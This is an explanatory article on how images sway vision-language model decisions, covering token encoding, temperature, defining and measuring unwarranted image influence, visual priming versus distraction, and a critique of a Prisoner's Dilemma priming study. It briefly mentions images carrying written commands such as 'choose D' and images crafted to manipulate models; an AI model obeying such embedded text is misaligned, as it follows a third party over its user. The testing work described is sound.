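# How images influence the decisions of vision-language models, and how to test for it

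## What it means for an image to influence a decision

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text or actions. It can also output a score or a set of coordinates (see *From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026, an introduction to the field). People use VLMs to answer questions about photographs, read charts, compare products on shopping sites and plan a robot's next step. The image should influence the model's decisions in all of these uses, but irrelevant details, such as the colour of a table cell or the room behind a piece of furniture, can also change which option the model picks. Researchers measure such unintended effects by changing the image, keeping the written task the same and checking how often the decision changes.

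### From pixels to tokens

Most current VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder, a neural network already trained on images, turns the picture into lists of numbers. A connector, often a small neural network, converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then produces the answer. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the combined image and text as a single stream of tokens, the units a language model works on. The model predicts the next text token from this stream in the usual way.

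*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, an open model from Google, converts an image into visual tokens. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, producing a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring patches reduces the grid to 16 by 16, which leaves 256 visual tokens, each covering 56 by 56 pixels. The model then multiplies each token by a learned matrix to give it the same width as a word token.

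Other models keep more detail. *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) reports that each visual token in Qwen3.8 covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a picture 800 pixels square becomes about 625 tokens. Fine patterns can still be lost within a token. In one example, a photograph shows a shoe with four white stripes. At the original size, the stripes span two tokens and the model counts three stripes. When the photograph is enlarged fourfold, they span eight tokens and the model counts four. Because size alone can change the answer, anyone comparing two images has to match their size in pixels as well as their content.

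Some VLMs have no vision encoder. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that instead projects image patches with a single matrix multiplication and passes them straight to the language model. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained models of this kind and found that the early layers of the language model took over the encoder's work. A test that compares only inputs and outputs applies equally to models with and without an encoder.

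Inside the language model, visual and text tokens interact through attention, the mechanism by which each token draws information from others. Usually a token can draw only on earlier tokens. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) points out that visual tokens therefore cannot draw on a question placed after the image, although the words of the question can draw on the image. As a result, the image enters the language model in the same form whatever the user then asks about it.

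Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, traced how evidence from an image reaches the answer in three open models (Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B). They asked each model whether a request was safe given a picture, then blocked chosen attention connections and measured how much of the difference between the "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts survived. Cutting the final token off from every visual token left at least 92% of the difference, while cutting off the text after the image instead left only 24–56%. Most of the evidence therefore passes from the picture into the words that follow it, and from there to the answer. The newer Gemma-4-26B and Muse-Glimmer-30B showed the same stages.

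This design does not remove irrelevant content before the language model receives it. Training may teach a model to give such content little weight, but one has to measure how little.

### From scores to probabilities

At the last position the language model assigns every possible next token a score, called a logit. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours the highest score. For a choice between two answers, C and D, the rule is

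P(C) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)),

where *z* is the score of C minus the score of D. Suppose C leads by 1. At a temperature of 1 the model picks C 73% of the time; at 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, C wins every time.

Suppose a different picture cuts that lead from 1 to 0.5. At a temperature of 1, the probability of C falls from 73% to 62%. If the lead had started at 5, the same cut would have lowered the probability only from 99.3% to 98.9%. At a temperature of zero, the model would choose C in every case. The same change in scores can therefore have very different effects on behaviour. Ong (2026), in *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, ran into this problem with models that nearly always made the same choice before seeing any image. He raised their temperature, and his settings ranged from 0.7 to 1.3.

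That remedy is no longer always available. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature a developer sends, and a developer in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models* quotes an error message that permits only the default value of 1. Many newer models also write out reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list this as always on for Claude Fable 5.2. The answer then depends on the reasoning the model happened to produce, so the scores at a single token no longer give the answer's overall probability. Testers have to estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. With 100 runs and a true probability of 50%, the estimate will typically be off by about five percentage points.

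### Defining image influence

With decisions expressed as probabilities, the definition is short. Image influence is the change in the probability of a decision caused by changing the image while the written task stays the same:

image influence = P(action | image A, task) − P(action | image B, task).

If a model approves a request in 70% of runs with image A and 55% with image B, the influence of A relative to B on approval is 15 percentage points. Influence is always relative to a comparison image, so a photograph of a beach may have one influence compared with a photograph of a forest and another compared with a blank square.

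The definition also covers choices between pictures. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, Pranav M R and colleagues (2026) edited product photos and other images to see which versions VLMs prefer. They model the chance of a VLM picking one picture over another with the same S-shaped curve as the temperature formula, replacing the gap in scores with a gap in "utility", a number inferred from the model's choices. An edit that raises a picture's utility relative to the other's makes the model more likely to pick it. Here "the image" in the definition means everything shown, so a tester changes it by swapping one picture and leaving the other unchanged.

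Two photographs can differ in lighting, objects, camera angle and many other ways, so a difference in probability does not show which part of the image caused it. Researchers therefore build counterfactual image pairs, which are made to differ in only one chosen feature. *CounterCount* (2026), a dataset for testing how models count, pairs a picture of an ordinary object or animal with an edited copy that has, for example, extra tails but the same viewpoint, background and lighting. If a model's answers for the two images differ, the edit is the likely reason.

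Such pairs are hard to make. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used a generative image editor to turn a traffic light red or put a detergent pod on a child's saucer, and found that the editor had also altered pixels elsewhere. They pasted only the edited region into the original picture, so that everything outside it was identical. The edits covered a median of 2.65% of the image. Mirroring is a simpler method, which *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies to questions whose answer is "left" or "right". It suits those questions well, but it reverses everything in the picture, including any text.

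### When influence is unwarranted

A VLM with no image influence would be useless, because its answers would never change with the image. The concern is unwarranted influence, which is image influence from a difference that gives no reason, under the stated task, to decide differently. Whether influence is unwarranted depends largely on the task, as three cases show.

*SAVeS*, a benchmark for safety judgments (Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem, 2026), includes the example of a household robot instructed to "put the items from the counter into the clear glass jar". If the items are candies, the robot can go ahead. If they are laundry detergent pods and the jar has a label meant for children, it should refuse. The instruction is the same in both scenes, so the image should strongly influence the answer, and a model fails if the image has little or no influence. If the task were instead to "count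 the items on the counter", replacing five candies with five pods would give no reason to change the answer from five.

In one of Ong's experiments, the model plays a game in which each of two players picks C or D, and an image of a table shows how many dollars each will lose. If both pick C, they lose 1 each, and if both pick D, they lose 3 each. If one picks C and the other picks D, the player who picked C loses 5 and the other loses nothing. One version of the table shades the cell for mutual C green and the cell for mutual D red, and the other version swaps the colours. The dollar amounts are the same in both versions and the prompt gives the colours no meaning, so any resulting shift in the model's choice is unwarranted.

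The model is wrong to follow the colour here because the numbers already show what each choice costs. If they were missing or ambiguous, following the colour would be a sensible guess about what the table's maker had in mind, since people do use red to mean "avoid". The same shift would also be correct if the prompt said that red cells are void.

In the hardest case, a seller replaces the plain white background in a photograph of a chair with a sunlit terrace, and a shopping assistant asked to find the better chair now prefers it. The realistic setting may show how big the chair is, and better light may reveal the grain of the wood, though the terrace itself seems to be no reason to buy because it doesn't come with the chair. The influence is clearly unwarranted only if the two photographs show the same facts about the chair. Cherep and colleagues instructed their image editor to keep the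 product the same, but they concede that the boundary between presentation and substance can be fuzzy and that some of their edits may rationally make an item more attractive. Some of their product edits changed much more than the scenery, opening the item to show its contents or altering its material. If the task were instead to choose the better photograph for a catalogue, the terrace would be part of what the model is supposed to judge.

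Sometimes the task does not settle what is relevant. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2025) tested VLMs on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as an elephant with the texture of a bottle. Humans name the shape 96% of the time, but the paper notes that either answer would be correct going by the information alone. Rewording the prompt moved the models' share of shape-based answers to as low as 49% or as high as 72%. Those models were of the GPT-4V generation, and the figures may not carry over to current ones. With any model, a tester should write down what the task makes relevant before calling an influence unwarranted, and ideally before seeing any results.

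### Irrelevant images, irrelevant features and written instructions

An image the task does not need can have an unwarranted influence on a decision. In another of Ong's experiments, the prompt includes a picture of a kind or selfish person, but its text already contains all the rules of the game. Anyone worried about the picture's effect can leave it out without losing any information the task requires.

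The coloured table is a relevant image with an irrelevant feature. It shows the dollar amounts that the decision depends on, but the problem comes from its shading, which carries no information about the task. In a follow-up with one model, Pixtral-12B, Ong removed the written explanation of the amounts, so the model needed the image. The backdrop behind the chair is also an irrelevant feature of a relevant image. A developer could try to remove only the irrelevant feature, but would first have to identify it.

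Written instructions inside an image need separate treatment from cues such as a colour or a facial expression. If the picture contains the words "choose D", a model may treat them as a command from its user, which raises the question of whose instructions it should follow. Other text, such as the label on the jar, is evidence about the scene, and a model that ignored the label would miss the danger. Hinojosa and colleagues also test an in-between case, a sticker reading "SAFE" laid over the image, which gives no order but makes a claim that nothing in the scene supports. People can also craft images to manipulate a model by any of these routes.

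### Whether a difference is real, and whether it is large

Because models answer with some randomness, two batches of runs will rarely give exactly the same count, even if the image makes no difference. Two statistics help to interpret the gap between the counts. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the image had no effect. A small p-value makes chance a poor explanation, but it is not the probability that the effect is real, and it is a poor guide to the effect's size. An effect size measures how large the gap is.

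In Ong's experiment with coloured tables, Qwen 2.5 VL picked D in 408 of 1,000 rounds when the mutual-D cell was red and in 463 of 1,000 when it was green. The influence of colour is 5.5 percentage points. The p-value is 0.013, meaning that a gap at least this big would turn up about once in 77 attempts if colour made no difference. Ong measures effect size with the phi coefficient, which here runs from 0 (no association between table and choice) to 1 (a perfect association). Phi was 0.06 for Qwen, which is tiny. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the count rose from 380 to 964, and phi was 0.62. Both results are statistically significant at the common cut-off of 0.05, even though colour changed Gemini's choices far more than Qwen's. Ong did not test newer versions of either model.

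The p-value also depends heavily on the number of runs. If Qwen had shown the same percentages over 100 rounds per table, the p-value would have been about 0.43, and most readers would have dismissed the result. Over 10,000 rounds per table, it would have been far below one in a billion. Phi would have been 0.06 in both cases. Extra rounds also can't make up for a shortage of images. All 2,000 of Qwen's choices came from a single pair of tables, so the p-value rules out luck in the sampling for that pair but doesn't show whether another pair of red and green tables would have the same effect.

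## Visual priming and how it differs from distraction

A model completing the sentence "I work for ..." may become more likely to write "Apple" if the prompt includes a picture of an iPhone. The picture is a visual prime, an image that the task does not need and whose content relates to one of the possible responses. Distraction is a change in performance caused by irrelevant input, regardless of the input's meaning. For example, an extra image can make a model less accurate without favouring any particular answer.

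The word "priming" comes from psychology, where it refers to one very reliable effect and several that other laboratories have failed to reproduce. The strength of a comparison between models and people therefore depends on which kind of priming is meant.

### Priming in people

In psychology, priming is the effect of one stimulus on how a person responds to a later one. In the classic case, semantic priming, people recognise the word "doctor" faster after reading "nurse" than after reading "cat". The usual explanation is spreading activation, in which activating one concept in memory partly activates the concepts linked to it, so a person needs less input to recognise them. *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* (2025) analysed data from 25,163 people in 19 languages, following a protocol that the journal had accepted in advance, and found the effect again.

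Social priming is the bolder idea that activating a concept also changes what people do. In the best-known experiment, Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996) asked 30 students to unscramble sentences. Some students got sentences containing words associated with old age, such as "Florida", "bingo" and "wrinkle", but no words about slowness. An accomplice with a hidden stopwatch then timed each student walking 9.75 metres down a corridor. Those given the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average, and the others took 7.30. A repeat with another 30 students gave almost the same result. Another of their experiments used photographs as primes. A computer flashed the faces of Black or white men for 13 to 26 milliseconds, too briefly for students to notice, then falsely reported that their work had been lost. Students shown Black faces reacted with more hostility.

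Psychologists often express such differences as Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). A *d* of 0.8 counts as large. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a critical history on a research blog, reports values of 1.04 and 0.79 for the two walking effects.

Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the walking experiment with 120 students and infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. The old-age words made no significant difference to walking time (6.27 seconds with them, 6.39 without). In a follow-up, they led half their experimenters to expect slow walking from primed students and the other half to expect fast walking. The sensors recorded a slowdown only when the experimenter expected one. FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior*, an entry in an online atlas of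 replications, lists one other replication attempt, which also failed.

The dispute extends well beyond walking speed. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 862 measured effects of primes such as words, banknotes and flags on behaviour. The average *d* was 0.37, with slightly larger effects for visual primes (0.43) than verbal ones (0.34). But researchers may leave disappointing results unpublished. Adjusting for severe publication bias lowered the average to 0.27 or 0.03, depending on the form of bias assumed. The 13 effects from preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to a plan before collecting data, averaged 0.02.

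Dai and colleagues conclude that priming is real, and regard 13 effects, mostly from replications, as too few to show otherwise. Their argument looks weaker given the 70 close replications of social priming that Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) collected in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*. Twelve of the 18 attempts that involved an original author succeeded, but none of the 52 by independent teams did, and the average effect in those 52 was 0.002. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) adds that 84% of the effects in the 2023 analysis came from primes people could see. Few psychologists doubt that a visible cue can sway someone, but they dispute whether it can do so without the person being aware of its influence.

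The evidence is therefore strong for semantic priming of word recognition and weak for social priming of behaviour. Showing pictures of kind and selfish people beside a game, as Ong did, resembles social priming, whereas the experiment described next is closer to semantic priming.

### Adding pictures to questions that don't need them

Yoshida, Sakajo and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Priming Effect on Large-scale Vision Language Models*, gave four models two tasks that text alone is enough to solve. One had 13,307 factual questions, such as which position the ice-hockey player Roman Turek plays (goaltender). The other had 1,821 sentences from film reviews, which the model had to label positive or negative. Each question came with one of four kinds of image:

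- **Guiding images** pointed towards the correct answer. For a factual question, this was a picture from the Wikipedia article on the person or thing in question. For a review, it was an emoji with the same sentiment as the sentence.
- **Misleading images** pointed towards a wrong answer. The researchers chose two for each type of factual question, and used an emoji with the opposite sentiment for each review.
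- **Unrelated images** were guiding images from other factual questions or, for reviews, a neutral emoji.
- **Noise images** consisted of random pixels.

The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to a set of candidate answers and took the most probable as its choice, rather than having the model write an answer freely. The table gives the proportion of correct choices.

| Task and model | Text only | Guiding | Misleading | Unrelated | Noise |
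|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts: Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.491 | 0.577 | 0.433 | 0.449 | 0.500 |
| Facts: mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 0.505 | 0.569 | 0.467 | 0.474 | 0.506 |
| Facts: Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.652 | 0.726 | 0.579 | 0.597 | 0.632 |
| Facts: Phi-3.5-vision | 0.530 | 0.618 | 0.461 | 0.494 | 0.520 |
| Sentiment: Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.872 | 0.930 | 0.808 | 0.885 | 0.881 |
| Sentiment: mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 0.861 | 0.940 | 0.831 | 0.912 | 0.920 |
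| Sentiment: Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.921 | 0.950 | 0.796 | 0.890 | 0.836 |
| Sentiment: Phi-3.5-vision | 0.909 | 0.998 | 0.164 | 0.907 | 0.912 |

Guiding images raised accuracy in every row of the table, by an average of 0.071, and misleading images lowered it in every row, by an average of 0.151. Yoshida and colleagues report much smaller average changes for unrelated images (0.025) and noise (0.005), although the average for unrelated images is about 0.017 when calculated from the accuracies in the table.

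Phi-3.5's large drop on sentiment accounts for more than half of the average drop from misleading images. Without it, the average drop is 0.065, about as large as the gain from guiding images. The average effect of noise is tiny, but some models changed in opposite directions. On sentiment, Llama-3.2 lost 0.085 and mPLUG-Owl3 gained 0.059, so adding random pixels is evidently not neutral for every model.

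It is also unclear how much of the change on the factual questions is priming. A photograph of Turek in a goaltender's mask and pads would be evidence for the correct answer, and a model would be right to use it. Unrelated pictures lowered accuracy by an average of 0.041, over two-thirds of the 0.060 drop with misleading ones, so most of the harm from a misleading picture may come from adding any irrelevant image.

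All four were small open models from 2024 and early 2025, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to larger or newer models.

### Measuring smaller shifts with facilitation

Accuracy changes only when a different answer comes out on top. To detect smaller shifts, Yoshida and colleagues used facilitation, the change in the log-probability of a target answer when one image replaces another:

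F = log P(T | C, image 1) − log P(T | C, image 2).

Here the target T is the correct answer, and C is the question text. Image 2 was always the noise image. For answers longer than one token, the researchers averaged the log-probability over the tokens. A positive F means image 1 made the correct answer more probable than noise did.

Llama-3.2 had an F of −0.735 on the factual questions with misleading images. Reversing the logarithm gives e^(−0.735) ≈ 0.48, so a misleading image typically cut the probability of each token in the correct answer to about 48% of what it was with a noise image. A token with a probability of 50% would fall to 24%. A three-token answer would fall to about 11% of its original probability, because the reduction applies to each token.

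The misleading content had an effect, but a much smaller one relative to unrelated pictures than to noise. Llama-3.2 had an F of −0.735 with misleading pictures and −0.570 with unrelated ones. The difference is −0.165, a factor of 0.85. Across the four models, this factor ranges from 0.67 for Phi-3.5 to 0.95 for mPLUG-Owl3.

On factual questions, guiding pictures gave a positive F in three of the four models, while the fourth, Qwen2.5-VL, had an F of −0.046. F showed no consistent pattern on sentiment, and some values seem to contradict the accuracies. For example, Llama-3.2 had an F of −0.831 with guiding emojis, even though its accuracy was 0.950 with them and 0.836 with noise.

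The two measures can disagree because facilitation (F) depends only on the probability of the correct word, while accuracy depends on whether that word is more probable than the alternative. If an emoji lowers the log-probabilities of both "positive" and "negative" but lowers the wrong word's more, F is negative and accuracy can rise. Llama-3.2's average log-probability for the correct word beside noise was −11.38, or roughly 1 in 88,000, so the model would hardly ever have written that word if it were free to write any word. For a choice between two words, the gap between their log-probabilities is a better guide than either one alone.

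### Phi-3.5 and the contrary emoji

Phi-3.5 labelled 90.9% of the reviews correctly from text alone, but 16.4% when the emoji had the opposite sentiment. It was also confident in its mistakes, and its calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) rose from 0.024 to 0.664. Yoshida and colleagues had checked beforehand that all four models could identify the emotion in each emoji.

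The emoji may have primed the model, shifting its judgment of the sentence. Alternatively, the model may have judged whether the emoji, rather than the sentence, was positive or negative. The prompt asked about "this sentence", but the answer format allowed only the two labels, so the model had no way to show which item it was judging.

Phi-3.5's results with neutral emojis don't fit the explanation that it judged the emoji instead of the sentence in a fixed share of cases. If it judged the sentence with its usual 90.9% accuracy the rest of the time, it would have to judge the emoji in 82% of cases to score 16.4% with contrary emojis. It would then score 98.4% with matching emojis, close to the actual 99.8%. But a neutral emoji has no correct label, so judging it would give the right answer for the sentence only about half the time. Overall accuracy with neutral emojis would then be around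 57%, far below the actual 90.7%.

So Phi-3.5 can't have been judging the emoji regardless of what it showed. It could have switched to judging the emoji only when the emoji had a clear sentiment, or it could have combined the emoji with the review and given the emoji far too much weight. If it combined them, mildly worded reviews should flip more often than emphatic ones, whereas if it switched, the wording should make little difference. Asking the model to name what it is judging, or telling it to ignore the picture, would provide further evidence.

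Whichever explanation is right, the emoji is a visual prime, and its influence is unwarranted because the task was to judge the sentence. A frowning face beside a message is often a clue to the message's tone, which may be why it affected the model's judgment so much.

### What distraction looks like

Phi-3.5's errors followed the meaning of the emoji. Distraction, by contrast, lowers performance even when the extra images favour no answer. *Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 9,052 multiple-choice questions about pictures, covering skills such as counting and judging where objects are. Each question needed one image, and the researchers added up to five others. For most questions, they rejected any extra image that could support an answer. They also rotated the answer options so that a preference for one position, such as option B, could not distort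 the results.

Adding one irrelevant image lowered the average accuracy of three open models (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B) by 3.7 percentage points, and adding five lowered it by 13.3. With black images of the same size, the drops were 0.9 points for one image and 3.2 for five. About three-quarters of the loss with five images therefore came from what the pictures contained, and the rest from the longer input. The researchers did not test newer or larger models.

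Choosing the wrong image does not seem to explain most of Qwen2.5-VL's drop in accuracy. The model picked out the relevant image at least 81% of the time on every set of questions, yet its accuracy still fell by 13.1 points. Telling it which image to use recovered only 2.3 of those points. In cases where it had chosen correctly, removing the other images restored its accuracy fully. Choosing the wrong image was a serious problem for LLaVA-OneVision, which picked out the relevant one only 26–34% of the time when there were six to choose from.

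To find out how irrelevant images interfere, Huynh and colleagues blocked selected attention connections in Qwen2.5-VL. They first tested questions that the model had answered correctly with one image but wrongly with six. Preventing the text after the images from attending to the irrelevant ones in layers 9–17 of 28 corrected 47% of these errors. The same block introduced errors in only 5% of the answers that had stayed correct with six images. Blocking attention to the irrelevant images from only the final token, where the model produces its answer, corrected 3% of the errors. Irrelevant content thus takes much the same route through the words of the question as Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found for relevant evidence. This makes it hard to block one without the other, unless something outside the model has already labelled which images are relevant.

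Huynh and colleagues made Qwen2.5-VL more accurate in the presence of irrelevant images by fine-tuning it to give the same distribution of answers with and without them. With five irrelevant images, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 67.0% under a stricter score that requires the right answer in every rotation of the options. Ordinary training on the same examples, with the irrelevant images included, reached 64.1%, so most of the gain came from practice with such images.

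The study counted wrong answers but did not measure whether they leaned towards anything in the irrelevant pictures, which a test for priming needs to do. The simplest design uses two extra images with opposite meanings, matched in size and complexity, plus a neutral one. Priming would shift answers in opposite directions for the two opposite images, while pure distraction would worsen answers by similar amounts for all three. By this standard, Phi-3.5's sentiment results clearly show directional influence, while the results on factual questions show a mixture, probably with more distraction than priming.

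### Do models and people share a mechanism?

Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the resemblance to human priming means models may share aspects of human cognitive mechanisms. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A related picture shifts a model's answers towards what the picture suggests.
2. Related stimuli shift people's responses in the same way.
3. If two systems' responses shift in the same way, similar mechanisms probably produce the shifts.
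4. Models and people therefore probably share a mechanism.

The claim about models has reasonable support. Guiding and misleading images moved accuracy in the expected directions in all eight rows of the table. However, facilitation on the sentiment task was erratic, and distraction explains part of the change on factual questions.

The resemblance to priming in people is looser. The best-established human effect concerns how quickly someone recognises a word, whereas Yoshida and colleagues measured which answer a model preferred and how strongly. They did not test people on the same tasks. People might well hesitate over a glowing review with a frowning emoji beside it, but they would be unlikely to call such reviews negative 84% of the time.

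The inference from similar responses to similar mechanisms is the weakest step. In the follow-up by Doyen and colleagues, students walked more slowly after reading words about old age, as the theory of social priming predicts, but only if the experimenter expected them to. This left the theory's explanation in doubt even though the predicted response had appeared. Claims that models have fast and slow modes of thinking rely on the same inference when they are based only on the models' answers.

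The models' behaviour also has a simpler explanation, which doesn't require spreading activation. Training teaches a VLM to predict text from everything in its input, and the pictures in its training data usually match the accompanying text. A picture of an iPhone makes "Apple" a better prediction, so the model raises its probability. It does this even when the picture is irrelevant, because it has seen few examples with irrelevant pictures. This explanation fits Huynh and colleagues' finding that practice with irrelevant images reduces the problem.

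A defender of the human comparison could reply that spreading activation may be how the brain uses context to predict what comes next, which would make the two explanations compatible. But the shared mechanism would then be just using context to make predictions, which phone autocomplete also does.

In a typical semantic priming experiment, the first word has gone by the time the second appears, so its effect must persist in memory, whereas a VLM can keep drawing on the image tokens while it answers. Researchers could check whether the pairs of concepts that produce the most priming in people also produce the most facilitation in models. *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* includes a large database of human results for comparison. A close match would show that models and people have similar associations. But models could have learned those associations from text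 that people wrote, so evidence for a shared mechanism would also have to come from experiments on how each system processes the prime.

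## Kind and selfish images in a Prisoner's Dilemma

Ong asked six VLMs to choose between cooperating and acting selfishly in a Prisoner's Dilemma, with a picture of a kind or selfish person beside the rules. Five of the six chose the selfish option more often with the selfish pictures. In a second experiment, Ong coloured the table of payoffs, and one model's choices changed much more than they had with any set of pictures of people. The study appeared in April 2026, but its models date from 2024 and early 2025.

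### The game and its wording

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In Ong's version, each player picks C for "cooperate" or D for "defect", though the prompt never explains the letters. If player B picks C, player A loses $1 by picking C and nothing by picking D. If B picks D, A loses $5 by picking C and $3 by picking D. A therefore always loses less by picking D, and so does B, but if both pick D, they lose $3 each instead of the $1 each they would lose if both picked C.

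The reasoning changes if the same players will meet again, because cooperating now may lead to cooperation later and defecting may bring retaliation. Tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated game, starts with C and then copies the other player's last move.

The prompt describes a competition "played repeatedly against another player", but every copy of it also contains the line "No prior rounds". The study's 200 "rounds" are 200 separate answers to the same opening question, with no opponent and no second round. The results therefore cover only first moves and can't show how a model reacts to betrayal, or whether an image's influence fades as a game goes on. The prompt also omits the number of rounds and any instruction to keep losses low, so neither C nor D is a mistake, and only a difference in choices between images counts as unwarranted influence.

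The wording of such a game can greatly affect how models play it. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) tested the first moves of GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, with 20 runs for each of several descriptions of the game. When the prompt named the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, both models cooperated every time, even when the payoffs were swapped so that "cooperate" was the selfish move. When the prompt omitted the name and called the options X and Y, the models mostly followed the payoffs, picking Y in 0–25% of runs with the original payoffs and in 70–100% after the swap.

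The image study keeps the neutral story about a competition and lost dollars but goes back to labelling the choices C and D, as is usual in game theory. Models may therefore still have recognised the game.

### Results for kind and selfish people

Ong prompted three image generators for pictures of "kind and helpful" people and "selfish and aggressive" people, and made 30 images for each category. Each model answered 200 times per image. The table gives the average number of D choices per 200 answers.

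| Model | Temperature | Kind images | Selfish images | Difference (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.0005 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.0 | 3.2 | 13.9 | 5.4 | 0.00003 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3 | 183.4 | 193.5 | 5.0 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 0.7 | 59.6 | 76.8 | 8.6 | 0.000002 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.7 | 126.3 | 146.5 | 10.1 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.7 | 158.8 | 158.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

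The p-values appear to be one-sided, counting only gaps in the predicted direction. Doubling them would still leave the first five below 0.05, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the two sets of images in those five models.

The 95% confidence interval for Llama 3.2's gap, estimated from the spread of the paired differences, runs from about −4 to +5 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed an effect nearly as large as Gemini's. Ong therefore goes too far in describing Llama as resilient, with no measurable influence from the images.

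Llama's answers also varied a lot from image to image. If every kind image had the same influence, the 30 counts would have a standard deviation of about 6 from chance alone, but the actual standard deviation was 17.5. Llama evidently responded to something in the pictures, but it did not correspond to whether they were kind or selfish.

The same variation makes the positive results harder to interpret. Pixtral's counts had a standard deviation of 24.8 among the kind images, which is larger than the 20-answer gap between the two categories. If the counts are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen selfish image would produce more defection than a randomly chosen kind one about 73% of the time.

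It is also hard to know which feature of the pictures caused the gap, because the pictures are not counterfactual pairs. Ong balanced the two visual styles that one generator produced, but did not match the images in other ways, such as posture or the number of people. Another generator often returned near-copies that kept the characters and framing but replaced money with burgers, so there are fewer than 30 distinct scenes.

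### Adding any image at all

Before showing any pictures, Ong ran each model 200 times on the text alone. Pixtral defected 74 times. It defected 126 times on average with kind images and 147 times with selfish ones. Kind images therefore raised defection by 26 percentage points over no image, and selfish images raised it by another 10. A reader who compared only kind and selfish images would miss the first increase and might wrongly conclude that kind images make Pixtral cooperative.

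Among the other models, Qwen defected 80 times without an image, 60 times with kind images and 77 times with selfish ones, so the kind images seem to have had the larger effect. Llama's defections fell from 172 without an image to 159 with either type of image. Without an image, Claude never defected and Gemini defected all 200 times, so Claude's count could only rise and Gemini's could only fall. Gemini defected less often with selfish images than with none.

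Ong suggests distraction as a possible cause of these shifts and leaves them for later work. If an irrelevant image makes a model's choices less consistent, a model that nearly always picks one option will move towards an even split, as Claude, Gemini and Llama did. But distraction can't fully explain the shifts in Pixtral, which went from 37% defection to well over half, or Qwen, which moved away from an even split.

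The study didn't include neutral pictures, such as landscapes or people standing in a queue. Adding them would show how images unrelated to kindness affect the model's choices. The study also didn't swap the letters that stood for cooperating and defecting. Doing so in half the runs would show whether Pixtral was moving towards defection or merely towards the letter D.

### Models that nearly always make the same choice

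Ong chose temperatures to avoid extreme baselines, but without an image, Claude still never defected and Gemini always did. He acknowledges that such skewed results make the statistical tests less reliable and may hide real effects.

The models can't be ranked by how much the images affected them, because the order depends on the measure. In percentage points, Pixtral shifted the most, followed by Qwen, and GPT-4o shifted the least of the five that responded. But when a model defects only 0.3% of the time, even a large relative change is small in percentage points. Measured in odds (the chance of D divided by the chance of C), the order is different. Switching from kind to selfish images multiplied GPT-4o's odds of defecting by about 5, Claude's by 4.6, Gemini's by 2.7, Pixtral's by 1.6 and Qwen's by 1.5.

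Both scales are valid. Percentage points are better for estimating how many decisions will change, and odds are better for measuring how strongly the image affects the model's scores.

If Pixtral's choices follow the formula that converts scores to probabilities, running it at a temperature of 1.3 instead of 0.7 would have cut the gap between its responses to kind and selfish images from about 10 percentage points to 6, even with the same images and underlying scores. Comparing Pixtral at 0.7 with GPT-4o at 1.3 therefore partly reflects the difference in temperature.

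### Recomputing the effect sizes

Ong reports Cohen's *d* of 1.31 for GPT-4o and values above 1.2 for Claude, Qwen and Pixtral, and calls these effects large. The numbers are too high. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula pools their standard deviations:

d = (m₂ − m₁) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2),

where *m* is a group's average and *s* its standard deviation. The published values instead match, to within about 2%,

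d = (m₂ − m₁) / (√(s₁² + s₂²) / 2).

The formula used for *d* divides by two outside the square root instead of inside it, which makes every *d* about 1.41 times as large as it should be. With GPT-4o's standard deviations of 1.10 and 3.75, the usual formula gives a *d* of 0.93.

There is another way to do the calculation. Ong's significance test pairs each selfish image with a kind one, and the effect size that goes with such a test is the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences. For GPT-4o that is 2.47 / 3.88, or 0.64, about half the published figure. (The average difference is 2.47 here and 2.58 in the first table because the published averages for selfish images seem to leave out one of the 30.)

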